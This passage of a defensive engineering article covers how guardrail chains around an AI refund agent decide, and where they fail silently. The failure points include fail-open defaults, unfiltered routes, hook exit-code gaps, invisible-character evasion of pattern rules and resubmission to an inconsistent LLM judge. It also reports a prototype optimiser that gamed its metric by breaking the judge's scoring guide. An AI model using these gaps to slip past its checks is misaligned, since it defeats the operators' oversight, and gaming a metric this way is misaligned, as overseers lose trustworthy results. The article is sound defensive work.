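        decision = ALLOW

    return decision

if decide(refund_call, required_filters) == ALLOW:
    pay(refund_call)
```

The code issues a refund only if every required filter's verdict equals ALLOW. If it checked only that no verdict equals BLOCK, a refund could go through even when a filter crashed or gave an unexpected reply such as "probably fine". The code takes the list of required filters from the shop's settings, not from the filters that answered, so a filter that never ran also prevents the refund.

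The test for an empty list is necessary because a condition on every member of an empty list is automatically true. If the settings loaded as an empty list, code lacking this test would approve every refund without checking any. Cedar's algorithm avoids this problem by requiring at least one permit policy.

The payment code is inside the final condition, so if `decide` itself crashes, the program never runs it. The list does not include advisory filters.

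This version runs every filter before deciding. A faster version reaches the same decision by returning BLOCK as soon as any filter returns something other than ALLOW.

### When a model approves what a rule rejects

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that an LLM judge should not overrule a simple rule, though teams may want to allow it because the judge can take context into account and the rule can't. Wahi bases the argument on several months of running agents that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents.

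In Wahi's system, called PROCTOR, one model diagnoses why an agent failed some test cases and a second drafts a small change to the agent's prompt. Mechanical checks examine the change first. If it passes, a third model, the Teacher, grades it on matters that no mechanical rule can judge, such as whether a new instruction applies generally or merely memorises a test case. For a proposed change p, let M(p) be 1 if all the mechanical checks pass, and T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves. The system applies the change only if

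M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

which means both must be 1. A mechanical rejection overrides the Teacher's approval, and the Teacher's approval can never override a mechanical rejection. The system then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

An incident with an early prototype shows why Wahi distrusts the alternative. A model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The optimiser replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model then returned prose without ratings. The surrounding program couldn't read the replies and silently entered a 3 for every rating, recording a verdict where the model had given none. Since a 3 is close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the prototype adopted the broken instructions.

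Wahi describes the paper as a field report, and its test suites had 9 to 100 cases, so the paper is better evidence that the rule is sensible engineering than that it improves results.

The formula is the block-wins rule for two filters, since a rejection from the Teacher also stops the change. Under this rule, the model cannot review mechanical rejections and clear some of them. Escalation involves something similar, since a filter that uses more compute clears many of the requests that a lighter filter has flagged. A shop can use both the rule and escalation if it decides in advance which results are flags and which are blocks. For example, an unusual phrase in a claim can be a flag for the judge to consider, but a refund larger than the price of the order should be a block, however persuasive the customer's explanation.

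### When the order cannot change the decision

PROCTOR runs its mechanical checks first so that changes with obvious faults never reach the Teacher. This order saves work but doesn't affect the decision on a given change, as long as the Teacher would give the same grade either way.

The order of the filters cannot affect the decision if they all read the same text, none of them changes it, none keeps any memory that another check can affect, and a single block is enough to reject the request. Each filter's verdict then depends only on the text, so moving the filter to another position doesn't change its verdict. The chain allows the request only if every filter allows it, whatever their order. Stopping at the first block doesn't change the decision either, because the remaining filters could not have reversed it.

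This argument still holds when a filter returns no verdict, unless the filter's position affects whether it returns one. Position could matter, for example, if all the filters share one time limit and the last filter gets only the time the others leave.

Cedar was designed to meet these conditions. Its policies can't change the application's data, so the engine can evaluate them in any order or all at once, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. XACML also lets an engine process rules in any order under deny-overrides. OASIS prohibits side effects in functions that companies add to the language, because nobody can rely on a particular order of evaluation.

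XACML's first-applicable algorithm checks rules in their listed order and returns the result of the first one that applies, so changing the order can change the verdict. Suppose a shop has one rule that allows refunds under 100 dollars for long-standing customers and another that blocks a second refund on the same order. If a long-standing customer asks for a second refund of 60 dollars, the shop pays when the allowing rule comes first and refuses when the blocking rule does. An error in a rule also stops the evaluation with Indeterminate, so a later rule that would have denied the request never runs. Under deny-overrides, that later Deny would still win.

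Memory shared between checks has a similar effect. Suppose the shop adds a limiter that blocks a customer's fourth refund claim in a day. If the limiter runs before the judge, it counts every claim. If it runs after the judge in a chain that stops at the first block, it counts only the claims the judge allowed. So if the judge rejected a customer's first three claims, the limiter would block a genuine fourth claim only if it ran before the judge. Either policy might be sensible, but the shop should choose one deliberately.

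### Checking the text that will be sent

Rewrite steps are the most common exception in AI products, because masking and cleaning are ordinary parts of a chain. Suppose the shop's pattern rules block any message containing STAFF50, a discount code for employees, and a customer types the code with an invisible character between the letters and the digits. If the pattern rules run first, they find no match and return "allow". The normaliser then removes the invisible character, so the model receives STAFF50. Every component worked as designed, but the rules approved a different text from the one the model received.

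The shop avoids this by running the steps in the following order:

1. Normalise the text.
2. Apply the other rewrite steps, such as masking.
3. Run the checks on the result.
4. Send exactly that result.

If anything changes the text after the third step, the checks have to run again. Likewise, when PROCTOR's Teacher rejects a proposed change and the optimiser revises it, the revised version goes back to the mechanical checks, not straight to the Teacher. A program can enforce this rule by computing a fingerprint of the text it checked and refusing to send any text with a different fingerprint.

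This applies to tool calls as well as messages. Suppose the judge approves a refund of 60 dollars and the program then converts the amount to cents for the payment system. If a bug makes the conversion run twice, the shop pays 6,000 dollars when the judge approved only 60. The judge should therefore see the final call, with the amount and unit that the payment system will receive.

Programs sometimes reverse masking. For example, a later step may need to restore the customer's e-mail address to send a confirmation. Running all the filters on the restored text would send the address to services that the masker was supposed to hide it from. It may be enough to run a small local rule that checks that the program restored the customer's own address and changed nothing else.

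Cleaning can also destroy evidence. For example, invisible characters in the middle of a word are suspicious in themselves, but the normaliser removes them. The shop can run an extra check on the raw text to catch them, as long as the required checks still run on the final version.

Some products build this order in. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes a gateway that runs the guardrails that rewrite the prompt one after another, in an order the customer sets, before it starts those that only judge the prompt. The gateway also rewrites the model's answer before the final check.

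IBM's *OneShield*, by contrast, uses detectors that read the text and report their findings to a policy manager, which may then mask parts of it (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The released text can therefore differ from the text that the detectors read. This may rarely matter, since masking a phone number is unlikely to make a text harmful, but a strict reading of the four steps would require another round of checks.

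### Which check should run first

When the order of the checks can't change the decision, the shop can choose the order that costs least. Suppose it adds an LLM judge for incoming messages, so three independent checks read the same cleaned text before the model does. The refund judge isn't one of them because it can't run until the agent proposes a refund. The figures are illustrative.

| Check | Time | Share of messages blocked | Time divided by share |
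|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 1 ms | 2% | 50 ms |
| Content classifier | 40 ms | 5% | 800 ms |
| Message judge | 900 ms | 6% | 15,000 ms |

The last column is the average checking time each filter needs to block one message. If the checks run one after another and stop at the first block, the shop should order them from the lowest figure to the highest.

To see why, take two neighbouring checks A and B, with times c_A and c_B and blocking probabilities p_A and p_B. The second check runs only if the first one allows the message, so the average time for the pair is

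A first: c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A.

Running A first is faster when p_A × c_B is larger than p_B × c_A, that is, when c_A / p_A is smaller than c_B / p_B. Swapping the two doesn't affect the rest of the chain, because the checks before them have already run and the checks after them run only if both A and B allow the message. Any order that breaks the rule therefore has a neighbouring pair that the shop could swap to save time.

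For the shop's three checks, the recommended order takes on average

1 + 0.98 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 900 ≈ 878 ms.

The reverse order takes

900 + 0.94 × 40 + 0.94 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 938 ms.

The difference is only 60 ms, or about 6%, because a better order saves time only on blocked messages, and 87.5% of messages pass. A message that passes goes through all three checks, which takes 941 ms in any order. The saving would be much larger during an attack. If the pattern rules blocked half of all messages, the recommended order would take about 450 ms on average, compared with 938 ms for the reverse order.

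The previous section gave reasons to doubt that filters err independently, and their blocks may overlap too. In the extreme case, the classifier would block everything the pattern rules block, and the judge would block everything the classifier blocks. The recommended order would then average 895 ms, which is still faster than the reverse order. When filters overlap, the relevant block rate for each check is the share it blocks of the messages that reach it. If the checks are fail-closed, missing verdicts count towards that share because they also end the chain.

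The same formula works with money in place of time. The judge runs on 931 of every 1,000 messages in the recommended order and on all of them in the reverse order.

### Running checks in parallel

The shop could start all three checks at once instead of choosing an order. DeLuca and colleagues chose this for OneShield, whose detectors are independent services that keep no state. Detection then takes no longer than the slowest detector.

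If the shop started all the checks at once, a message that passes would take 900 ms instead of 941. If the program also stops as soon as any check blocks, the average time falls from 878 ms to 840. Both savings are small because the judge takes up nearly all the time in either arrangement. The judge would also start on all 1,000 messages instead of 931. A reasonable compromise is to run the pattern rules first and then the other two checks together. This takes 1 ms longer than starting everything at once, and the judge starts on 20 fewer messages in every 1,000.

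The shop could save far more time by running the checks alongside the model. TrueFoundry's gateway sends the request to the model once the prompt rewriting is done, and checks the prompt while the model is working. If a check fails before the model finishes, the gateway cancels the request. If the checks finish before the model produces its first words, they don't delay a harmless message.

This only works while the model's output can still be thrown away. A sent e-mail is hard to take back, and the shop may never recover a refund it has paid. TrueFoundry therefore runs all the checks on a tool call before the tool starts, even though that adds directly to the waiting time. In the shop's chain, the checks can still run in parallel with one another, provided the payment waits for every required verdict. The pseudocode needs little change, since its final test doesn't depend on when the verdicts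 arrived.

### A fixed order and repeatable verdicts

A fixed order doesn't guarantee that the same request always gets the same decision, because an LLM judge may answer differently when it is given the same claim twice, whatever its position in the chain. Cedar's engine does guarantee the same decision for the same request, data and policies.

Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged test suite typically changed the total result by at most one case, but individual verdicts may have varied more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Even small variation can matter when a customer keeps resubmitting a claim. If the judge blocks a particular false claim 70% of the time, and its answers vary independently, a customer who submits the claim three times has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of getting at least one approval. To prevent this, the shop could store the first verdict on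 a claim and reuse it when the same claim comes back.

A fixed order makes the log easier to interpret. If the chain stops at the first block and the log shows that the classifier blocked a message, an investigator knows that the pattern rules had already allowed it and which version of the text the classifier read. Counts also stay comparable from week to week. Suppose the classifier would block 5% of messages, including the 2% that the pattern rules block. Its logged block rate would be 3% of all messages when it runs second and 5% when it runs first. If the order varied, the shop might think the classifier was getting worse when only its position had changed.

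Teams that want this predictability can use a version of XACML's deny-overrides that must evaluate the rules in their listed order. It reaches the same decisions as the ordinary version. OASIS notes that in the ordinary version, the additional instructions that can accompany a decision may vary with the order of processing.

When a chain stops early, however, the log doesn't show what the remaining filters would have done. Ping Identity's policy editor also stops once the outcome is certain, but users can switch this off to get a complete audit trail and to debug complicated failures. One Cloud Please describes a fault that early stopping can hide. A policy allows logins either from the primary site or by a special emergency account, but the name of the emergency field is misspelled. The engine never reads that field while people log in from the primary site, so the policy appears to work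 until an emergency, when the special account can't get in.

The shop could stop at the first block on most requests and run every filter to completion on a small random sample, still blocking any request that a filter blocks. For each sampled request, the log should record whether each filter returned allow, block or no verdict. This would reveal broken filters that seldom run otherwise, and show how often filters block the same requests. A log from early stopping can't show this overlap because it contains at most one block per request.

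## How a check ends without a verdict, and what products then do

The pseudocode in the previous section records a missing verdict whenever a filter reports an error or times out. In real products, the failure is often harder to detect because the request looks like any other that passed. A filter may check only half of a message, or a gateway may change an error to "allow" before the company's own code receives it.

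The failures fall into five groups.

| Group | Typical cause | What the calling code receives | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Crash, timeout, exhausted quota | An error, unless a program in between hides it | An error or an unusually long call |
| Unusable answer | Reply in the wrong format, missing decision field | A reply without a verdict | A successful call, perhaps followed by a parsing error |
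| Partial check | Text cut at a length limit, or shown before the check ends | A normal verdict on part of the text | A normal verdict |
| Check never runs | A route, format or tool that the filter doesn't cover | Nothing | No entry |
| Result ignored | Swallowed error, wrong exit code, log-only mode | A block or an error that has no effect | Often a correct entry, beside a request that went ahead |

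A missing or unusable answer usually leaves an error in some log, but the logs can look normal for months when a check is partial, never runs or has its result ignored.

### No answer

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, runs prompts and answers through its own classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply still has status 200, the web's standard code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field.

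A program can handle every Azure block correctly and still miss an answer that was returned unfiltered. Azure returns status 400 when it blocks a prompt, and gives `content_filter` as the reason the text ended when it blocks an answer. In Microsoft's example of an unfiltered answer, both the status and the reason are ordinary. Microsoft advises developers to check that there is no error object, so withholding the text is up to them. Microsoft's page mentions no setting that would make the service withhold it, and gives no figure for how often filtering fails.

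Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older page from 2024, describes the same behaviour but calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". If the service uses the newer name, code copied from the older page would miss the error.

*Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for API7's AISIX gateway, says a check can end without a verdict because the gateway can't reach the filter service, or because the service times out, limits the number of calls or rejects the call. The cause affects when checks fail and for how long. Timeouts tend to be scattered and are more common when traffic is heavy. An exhausted quota also tends to come at busy times, but it may then stop every check until the quota resets. An expired password for the filter service stops every check until someone replaces it.

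The code that catches the error determines what result the rest of the program receives. NeuralTrust publishes sample code for connecting its filter to a gateway. If the developer chooses fail-open and the filter doesn't respond, this code returns the status "allow" with an empty list of findings. That would be hard to distinguish from a clean result in later steps, although the code also logs a warning that the traffic wasn't inspected. With fail-closed, the code returns status 503 (service unavailable).

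cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* takes the opposite approach. It describes a plugin that connects Prisma AIRS, a filter service from Palo Alto Networks, to the agent program OpenClaw. The plugin is fail-closed by default. When a scan fails, one of its components stores an artificial block result with the category "scan-failure" and marks every kind of attack as not detected. Later components can act on the block, and an investigator can still tell a broken scan from a real detection.

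A check can also fail inside the filter service, which may run several detectors of its own. Fiddler sells such a service and explains how to connect it to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a common interface to many companies' models. One setting controls what LiteLLM does when it can't reach Fiddler, and the default is to block the request. Another controls what happens when a detector inside Fiddler fails or times out, and if the customer leaves it out, the request goes through. A company could set the first to fail-closed, see it block requests during a network outage, and still have a fail-open filter whenever a single detector is overloaded.

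### An answer the program cannot use

Suppose the shop's refund judge must reply with a record containing a field called "decision". After a slight change to the model behind it, the judge starts replying in prose, or returns a record that includes the reason for its decision but not the decision. The server is up, the call succeeds and the response time is normal, so a monitor that watches only the server would report no problem.

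Cisco's DefenseClaw, a tool that checks the prompts and tool calls of coding agents, treats transport failures and response failures separately, according to Cisco's *Fail modes*. In a transport failure, the checking service is unreachable or reports a server error. In a response failure, the service rejects the request, or returns badly formed data or a record without the field that states the action. Cisco reasons that an unreachable service may only be restarting, while a nonsensical answer probably means that someone has misconfigured the system and should be told.

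Each kind of failure has its own setting, and both settings let the agent continue by default. After a response failure, the program prints a warning and adds an entry to a dedicated failure log. The operator learns of the misconfiguration only if someone reads that log or notices the warning.

A filter that applies fixed rules on the same machine as the gateway can also fail to return a verdict. AISIX's built-in keyword filter never calls an outside service, so it can't suffer a network timeout, but it has nothing to read when a request arrives in a form the gateway can't decode. *Guardrail Behavior* labels these cases `unscannable_body`. AISIX refuses such a request if any filter covering requests is fail-closed. If all of those filters are fail-open, the gateway lets the request through and records that it did so.

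A status code or an error name can also mislead the people who count failures. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.87.0 return status 500 for blocked requests, while later versions return 400. Since 500 means the server failed, a normal block looks like a crash. Many programs automatically retry after a server error, so they might resend a blocked request. Each retry gives an inconsistent LLM judge another chance to allow it.

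The word "exception" causes similar confusion. Programmers normally use it for an error that interrupts a program. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* explains that in NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source filter library, an event such as `InputRailException` means a filter has worked and blocked something, so a team that counted these events as failures would be counting blocks. In AISIX's metrics, the result "blocked" is also ambiguous, because it covers both blocks by policy and blocks after an outage. A second label gives the type of error so operators can separate the two.

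### A check of only part of the text

Many classifiers accept a limited amount of text, and the surrounding program may cut off the rest. Suppose the shop's content classifier reads only the first 500 words of a message, and a customer pastes in a 900-word e-mail exchange. The classifier scores the first 500 words at 0.04 and returns "allow". That verdict is correct for those words, but the model also receives the 400 words that the classifier never read. The log entry looks the same as one for a fully checked message unless the program also records how much text the classifier read.

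Splitting the text into pieces avoids cutting it off, but harmful content may then span two pieces. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, an older page for NeMo Guardrails, describes a filter that checks an answer in pieces of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) as the model produces it. The filter also receives some tokens from the end of the previous piece. If that overlap is too small, the filter may not recognise such content.

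Chat products usually stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. In its default mode, Azure checks each chunk of text before releasing it. Microsoft's 2024 page also describes an asynchronous mode that sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards. If the text breaks a rule, the service sends a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation and stops the stream. The user may already have read the passage by then, so the application has to remove it from the screen.

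In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the text starts to appear immediately. The service later reports protected material in a 991-character stretch it has already sent, and the stream ends.

A developer may choose this mode without thinking of it as a safety decision. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK library for building AI applications, lists the asynchronous filter as a fix some users reported for slow, uneven streaming. NeMo Guardrails offers the same choice through its `stream_first` setting. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* recommends turning it off when a policy requires inspection before anyone sees the text.

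AISIX holds back streamed text up to a limit, which is 262,144 bytes by default for filters with an adjustable limit. It blocks longer answers unless the operator has set it to release text it couldn't fully inspect. *Guardrail Behavior* notes that the gateway doesn't record such a release as a bypass, because the operator asked for it through a different setting. Even below the limit, if a supplier sends a new type of message that AISIX can parse but doesn't recognise, the gateway may relay it without extracting any text to check.

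Some partial checks are deliberate. Coding agents resend the whole conversation with every request, so a filter that reads all of it would keep blocking a session because of one old message. AISIX therefore lets operators limit a filter to the latest turn. The model still receives the older messages, and a filter that masks personal data does not mask them. This setting suits a filter that looks for new attacks better than one meant to keep card numbers from the model.

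### A check that never runs

A fail-closed setting blocks a request when a filter fails, so it has no effect if the program never calls the filter. *Guardrail Behavior* describes such a case in the AISIX gateway, which runs no filters on file uploads or downloads, whatever the operator has configured. A card number that a filter would block in a chat message can therefore leave the company in an uploaded file. The records for file requests have fields for filter results, but these stay empty, and nothing indicates that no filter ran. API7 advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

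Other products have similar gaps. TrueFoundry doesn't apply output filters to streamed answers, because those filters need the complete text, and it applies no filters to speech or realtime requests. Azure's filtering system doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper. A company that adds voice messages to a chatbot could therefore lose a check without changing any safety setting.

Some filters run only when a request names them. LiteLLM documents a connection to PromptGuard, an outside filter service, that has this default and also blocks requests by default when the service is unreachable. If a programmer forgets to name the filter, it doesn't check the request, and the blocking default has no effect. LiteLLM also lets operators restrict a filter to streamed or unstreamed requests, so an application that later switches from one to the other can skip the filter.

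An ordinary administrative change can also leave some requests unfiltered. Suppose the shop attaches a filter to one model in AISIX and later puts that model in a group so that the gateway can switch between suppliers. Requests addressed to the group skip the filter, even when the gateway sends them to that model, so the shop has to attach the filter to the group as well. If someone deletes the only model a filter was attached to, the filter stays in the settings but inspects nothing, and the gateway logs one warning.

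An agent's check may cover one tool but miss another that does the same thing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are small programs that run at certain moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can be limited to tools with certain names. If the name doesn't match, Claude Code skips the hook and the call proceeds. For example, a hook for Bash doesn't run when the agent uses PowerShell, though both run commands, so Anthropic's example for Windows names both.

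In one mode of the OpenClaw plugin, the model chooses when to scan. The plugin won't start if both this mode and fail-closed are switched on because, according to cdot65, the model might skip the scan during an outage, leaving no failed scan to block on. Few products reject a combination of settings for this reason, but the reasoning applies to any filter that runs only when something else calls it.

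The best-documented security flaw of this kind is in LiteLLM and is listed as CVE-2026-12797 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. VulDB published the entry, *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), on 21 June. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe that their blocklist and content checks are active, but the program does not validate the input. The public descriptions leave it unclear whether the program skips the check entirely or starts it without effect. In both cases, an administrator would see a filter in the settings but no blocked requests.

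Red Hat gives the flaw a preliminary severity of 4.3 out of 10 and calls it a problem of confidence in the controls, since it doesn't let an attacker run code or steal data. The score is reasonable for the gateway as software, but it doesn't measure the harm to a particular company, which depends on what the blocklist was meant to stop and whether another filter would have caught it.

### A result that the program ignores

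A filter can reach the right verdict and still fail to block an action. In Claude Code, a hook reports its result through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Anthropic documents that code 2 blocks the action, code 0 means success, and other codes are errors that don't block. But programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a hook that crashes will usually return 1, and a programmer who follows the convention may also return 1 intending to block the action. By default, the action goes ahead in both cases.

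The sample script in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* can report an error as a success. The script uses a separate program called jq to extract the proposed command, then searches it for a dangerous pattern. If jq isn't installed, the script gets an empty command, finds no dangerous pattern and returns 0, as it would for a harmless command. Anthropic tells readers to install jq first and explains that returning 0 without any output doesn't approve the call, which still goes through the agent's normal permission process. But if that process would allow the command, the script was the only check, and the command runs without it.

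When a filter fails in Mend's default mode, one field shows that it failed to execute and another shows that it did not trigger enforcement. A program that reads only the second field will treat a crashed filter like one that found nothing wrong. In strict mode, Mend collects all the filters' results and then raises an error, which stops the program unless the developer's code catches it.

Catching that error can undo the strict mode. Developers often wrap a call in code that catches every error, logs it and carries on, so that a small fault doesn't bring down the whole service. Around a safety filter, such code turns fail-closed into fail-open, even though the settings still show "strict".

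Log-only modes deliberately don't act on verdicts. TrueFoundry recommends starting a new filter in its Audit mode, which records violations but lets them through. The customer then moves to a mode that blocks violations but lets requests through when the filter fails with an error, and finally, if it needs strict compliance, to one that blocks in both cases. Starting in Audit mode is a sensible way to find false blocks before they affect users, but someone has to remember to change the mode. Until then, violations still get through, and a log full of correct detections can make the filter appear to be working.

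In log-only mode, AISIX marks log entries for flagged requests as "would block", which makes the mode easier to spot. NeMo Guardrails has no single switch for a log-only mode, so each application has to build its own. An administrator may have to read the application's code to find out whether a filter can block anything.

Programs can ignore settings as well as verdicts. DefenseClaw keeps an old field, `fail_mode`, for each kind of agent, and its inherited default is "closed". Cisco warns that the checking scripts don't read this field. They follow a newer one, which is open by default. An administrator who looks at the old field would reasonably conclude that a broken check blocks the agent, when by default it doesn't.

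Fiddler requires LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later because older versions silently ignore certain settings, including `fail_on_error`, which decides whether a failed filter blocks the request. A configuration file copied from the current documentation into an older installation would look correct but not work as described.

### What a useful log contains

The number of blocks is a poor guide to whether a filter is working. Suppose the shop's judge receives 1,000 refund calls a day and normally blocks 50. If it returns no verdict on 3% of calls and the chain is fail-open, it will block 48 or 49 a day, a drop too small to notice among normal daily variation. The number of verdicts shows the problem much more clearly, because there are only 970 for 1,000 calls.

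This comparison works only if the total comes from outside the filter. The payment system records every refund the shop paid, including those that reached it by a route the judge doesn't cover. The shop can use refund numbers to match payments with verdicts. A payment with no verdict means the judge gave no answer or never ran, and a payment matched to a block verdict means the program ignored the result. This matching would miss partial checks, so the log also needs to record how much text the filter read and how much the model received.

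The log should also record whether each verdict came from the filter or from the error-handling code. Otherwise an "allow" produced by the error-handling code, as in NeuralTrust's sample, would count as the filter's own verdict, and the totals would still match.

When a fail-open filter in AISIX fails and lets something through, the gateway stores the reason, such as a timeout at a named service, in the request's record. *Guardrail Behavior* lists some limits of this record. If several filters fail, it keeps only the first reason. A request can also be both bypassed and blocked, for instance when the input filter fails and the output filter then refuses the answer. The model has already received an unchecked prompt by then, and someone who looks only at requests that passed would miss it. An empty reason field also doesn't prove that the gateway inspected every byte.

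### What products do on error

The table shows what several products do by default when a check ends without a verdict, or which setting decides it. Most of the makers' pages are undated, so a customer should check them against the installed version.

| Product | No answer | Unusable answer or internal error | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Completes the request unfiltered | Completes it unfiltered if filtering can't finish | Microsoft, undated |
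| LiteLLM, general interface for filters | Blocks | Blocks | LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, undated |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Blocks | Allows if a detector inside Fiddler fails | Fiddler, undated |
| DefenseClaw | Allows | Allows, under a separate setting | Cisco, undated |
| TrueFoundry's gateway | Blocks under Enforce, allows under the other two modes | Same | TrueFoundry, undated |
| Mend's filter library | Continues | Continues | Mend, undated |
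| AISIX | Blocks | Blocks, with some exceptions | *Guardrail Behavior*, undated, covers version 0.11.0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Depends on the filter and how it is connected | Same | NVIDIA, undated |
| Claude Code, hooks that run a command | Doesn't block if the hook crashes with a code other than 2 | Doesn't block on exit codes other than 2 | Anthropic, 2025 |

Products have no common default for a check that ends without a verdict. Some of the differences follow from what the products are for, since DefenseClaw and Claude Code run on programmers' own machines, where a block interrupts the person who installed the check. But products with similar jobs also differ. The gateways LiteLLM and AISIX block requests by default when a filter breaks, while Routero, a smaller gateway, lets them through.

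A "fail-closed" setup may also block fewer failures than a customer expects. For a strict production system with a single customer, Cisco recommends setting DefenseClaw's response setting to closed and its transport setting to open. The agent then stops if the checking service sends an invalid response, but carries on if the service is down. Cisco recommends closing both settings only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection.

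LiteLLM likewise has two settings in its general interface, one for a filter that LiteLLM can't reach and one for any error from a filter. Connections to particular suppliers may use other names for these settings. The Vigil Guard connection fails closed when the service is unreachable, unless the operator changes the setting, according to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*. The connection to Palo Alto's service has a 10-second time limit and blocks requests by default when the service is unavailable, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. The operator can switch this to allow, but a configuration error still blocks the request. This exception makes sense because a wrong setting won't correct itself the way a brief outage does.

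NVIDIA is the most explicit about having no single failure policy. According to its FAQ, what the NeMo Guardrails library does after a failure depends on the engine, the filter and the outside service behind it. Developers who write their own filters have to define what happens on an error. Customers therefore need to look up each filter separately, and two filters in the same chain may well behave differently.

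Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let a request through by default when it couldn't reach a filter service. It now blocks the request by default, so an upgrade reverses the effect of a configuration file that doesn't mention the setting. An upgrade can also weaken a check. The fail-open setting used to have no effect on AISIX's keyword and personal-data filters. It now works, so a forgotten "true" lets through content that the gateway can't read. *Guardrail Behavior* advises operators to review these filters before they upgrade.

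All of this describes what the makers intend. The LiteLLM flaw shows that a filter can appear active in the settings and do nothing, so customers can use the documentation to learn which failures to look for, but not as proof that the chain will block a request.

### Questions to ask about any product

Before relying on a filter for refunds, the shop should be able to answer the following questions from the product's documentation. If it can't answer one, it should assume, until a test shows otherwise, that the refund goes through unchecked.

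1. What happens if the filter is unreachable, and does the same setting cover timeouts, exhausted quotas and unreadable replies?
2. What is the default if the settings file leaves this out, and in which version did it last change?
3. If the filter service runs several detectors, what does it return when one of them fails?
4. Which exact value blocks a request, and what does the program do with every other value?
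5. Which routes and formats does the filter skip? Uploaded files, speech, streamed answers and tool calls are worth checking one by one.
6. How much text does the filter read, and can a user see any of it before the check ends?
7. Does the filter run on every request by default, or only when a request or a rule names it?
8. How can an administrator tell that a filter is in log-only mode?
9. Which field or log entry shows that a check didn't run, and does it look different from an ordinary allow or block?

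## Whether to block or allow when a check fails

Products have no common default, so the shop has to choose one for each filter. The usual advice in computer security is to block. Whether that is right for the shop depends on how likely an unchecked request is to be harmful, and how much the shop would lose by allowing a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

### The argument for blocking

If timeouts affect honest and fraudulent refund claims equally, a claim whose check timed out is as likely to be fraudulent as any other, so the timeout alone doesn't justify blocking it.

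The case for blocking is much stronger if an attacker can cause the failure, for example by sending the judge a very long claim. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives an older example from computer networks. A switch normally uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the machine that should receive it. If an attacker fills the table with false addresses, some switches fall back to sending every message to every machine, and the attacker can read them all.

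AI agents can have the same weakness. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that let users of the OpenClaw agent install an untrusted plugin even though its security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low.

People also notice sooner when a check fails closed than when it fails open, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. MITRE warns that a system that fails open gives its administrators at least "a false sense of security". A good log also reveals open failures if someone reads it, but by then the shop has already paid.

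The shop can still pay a blocked refund later, but it may never recover one it has paid to a fraudster. Blocking is usually reversible, although some refusals also do lasting harm.

### A rule for weighing the two errors

Let q be the chance that a request without a verdict is harmful, L the loss if a harmful request passes, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

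q > C / (C + L).

Suppose one harmful request does as much damage as a thousand wrongful refusals, so L = 1,000C. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter fails at random, q is 0.01%. Even though the harm is a thousand times worse than a refusal, allowing an unchecked request does 0.1C of damage on average, while blocking it does almost 1C.

Now suppose that 0.1% of harmless requests lose their verdict by accident, and that attackers make the filter fail on half of the harmful ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 50 of those have no verdict. About 1,000 harmless requests have none either, so

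q = 50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%.

Allowing an unchecked request now costs about 48C on average, and blocking it still costs about 1C.

To find the point where the answer changes, let h be the share of all requests that are harmful, a the chance that a harmful request ends without a verdict, and e the same chance for a harmless request. Then

q / (1 − q) = h / (1 − h) × a / e.

With the figures above, blocking becomes the better choice once a is about ten times e. If accidents make the filter fail on 0.1% of harmless requests, blocking is better once attackers can make it fail on about 1% of theirs. If the judge times out on 3% of honest claims, attackers would have to make it fail on about 30% of theirs. A missing verdict is therefore more suspicious when it comes from a filter that rarely fails by accident.

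The shop seldom knows whether attackers have found a way to make the judge fail, but it can average q over the two cases, weighting each by its probability. If there is a 2% chance that the attack is under way and a 98% chance that failures are random, the average is about 0.1%, which is already at the threshold.

The shop should use the value of q it expects after switching to fail-open, because an estimate from past failures may be too low. While the judge is fail-closed, a fraudster gains nothing by making it time out, so almost all the unchecked claims in the log may be honest. Switching to fail-open would give fraudsters a reason to cause timeouts, and q would rise.

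In a complete outage, all requests lose their verdicts, so a and e are both 100% and q falls back to 1 in 10,000. The rule then favours allowing, but only if the mix of requests stays the same. If fraudsters learn that the shop is paying without checks, blocking becomes cheaper once just 1 claim in 1,000 is fraudulent.

The ratio of L to C also varies from request to request. If a wrongful refusal costs the shop 5 dollars in staff time and goodwill, and q is 4.8%, allowing and blocking cost the same when the refund is about 100 dollars. By this calculation, the shop should pay an unchecked 60-dollar claim and hold a 2,000-dollar one.

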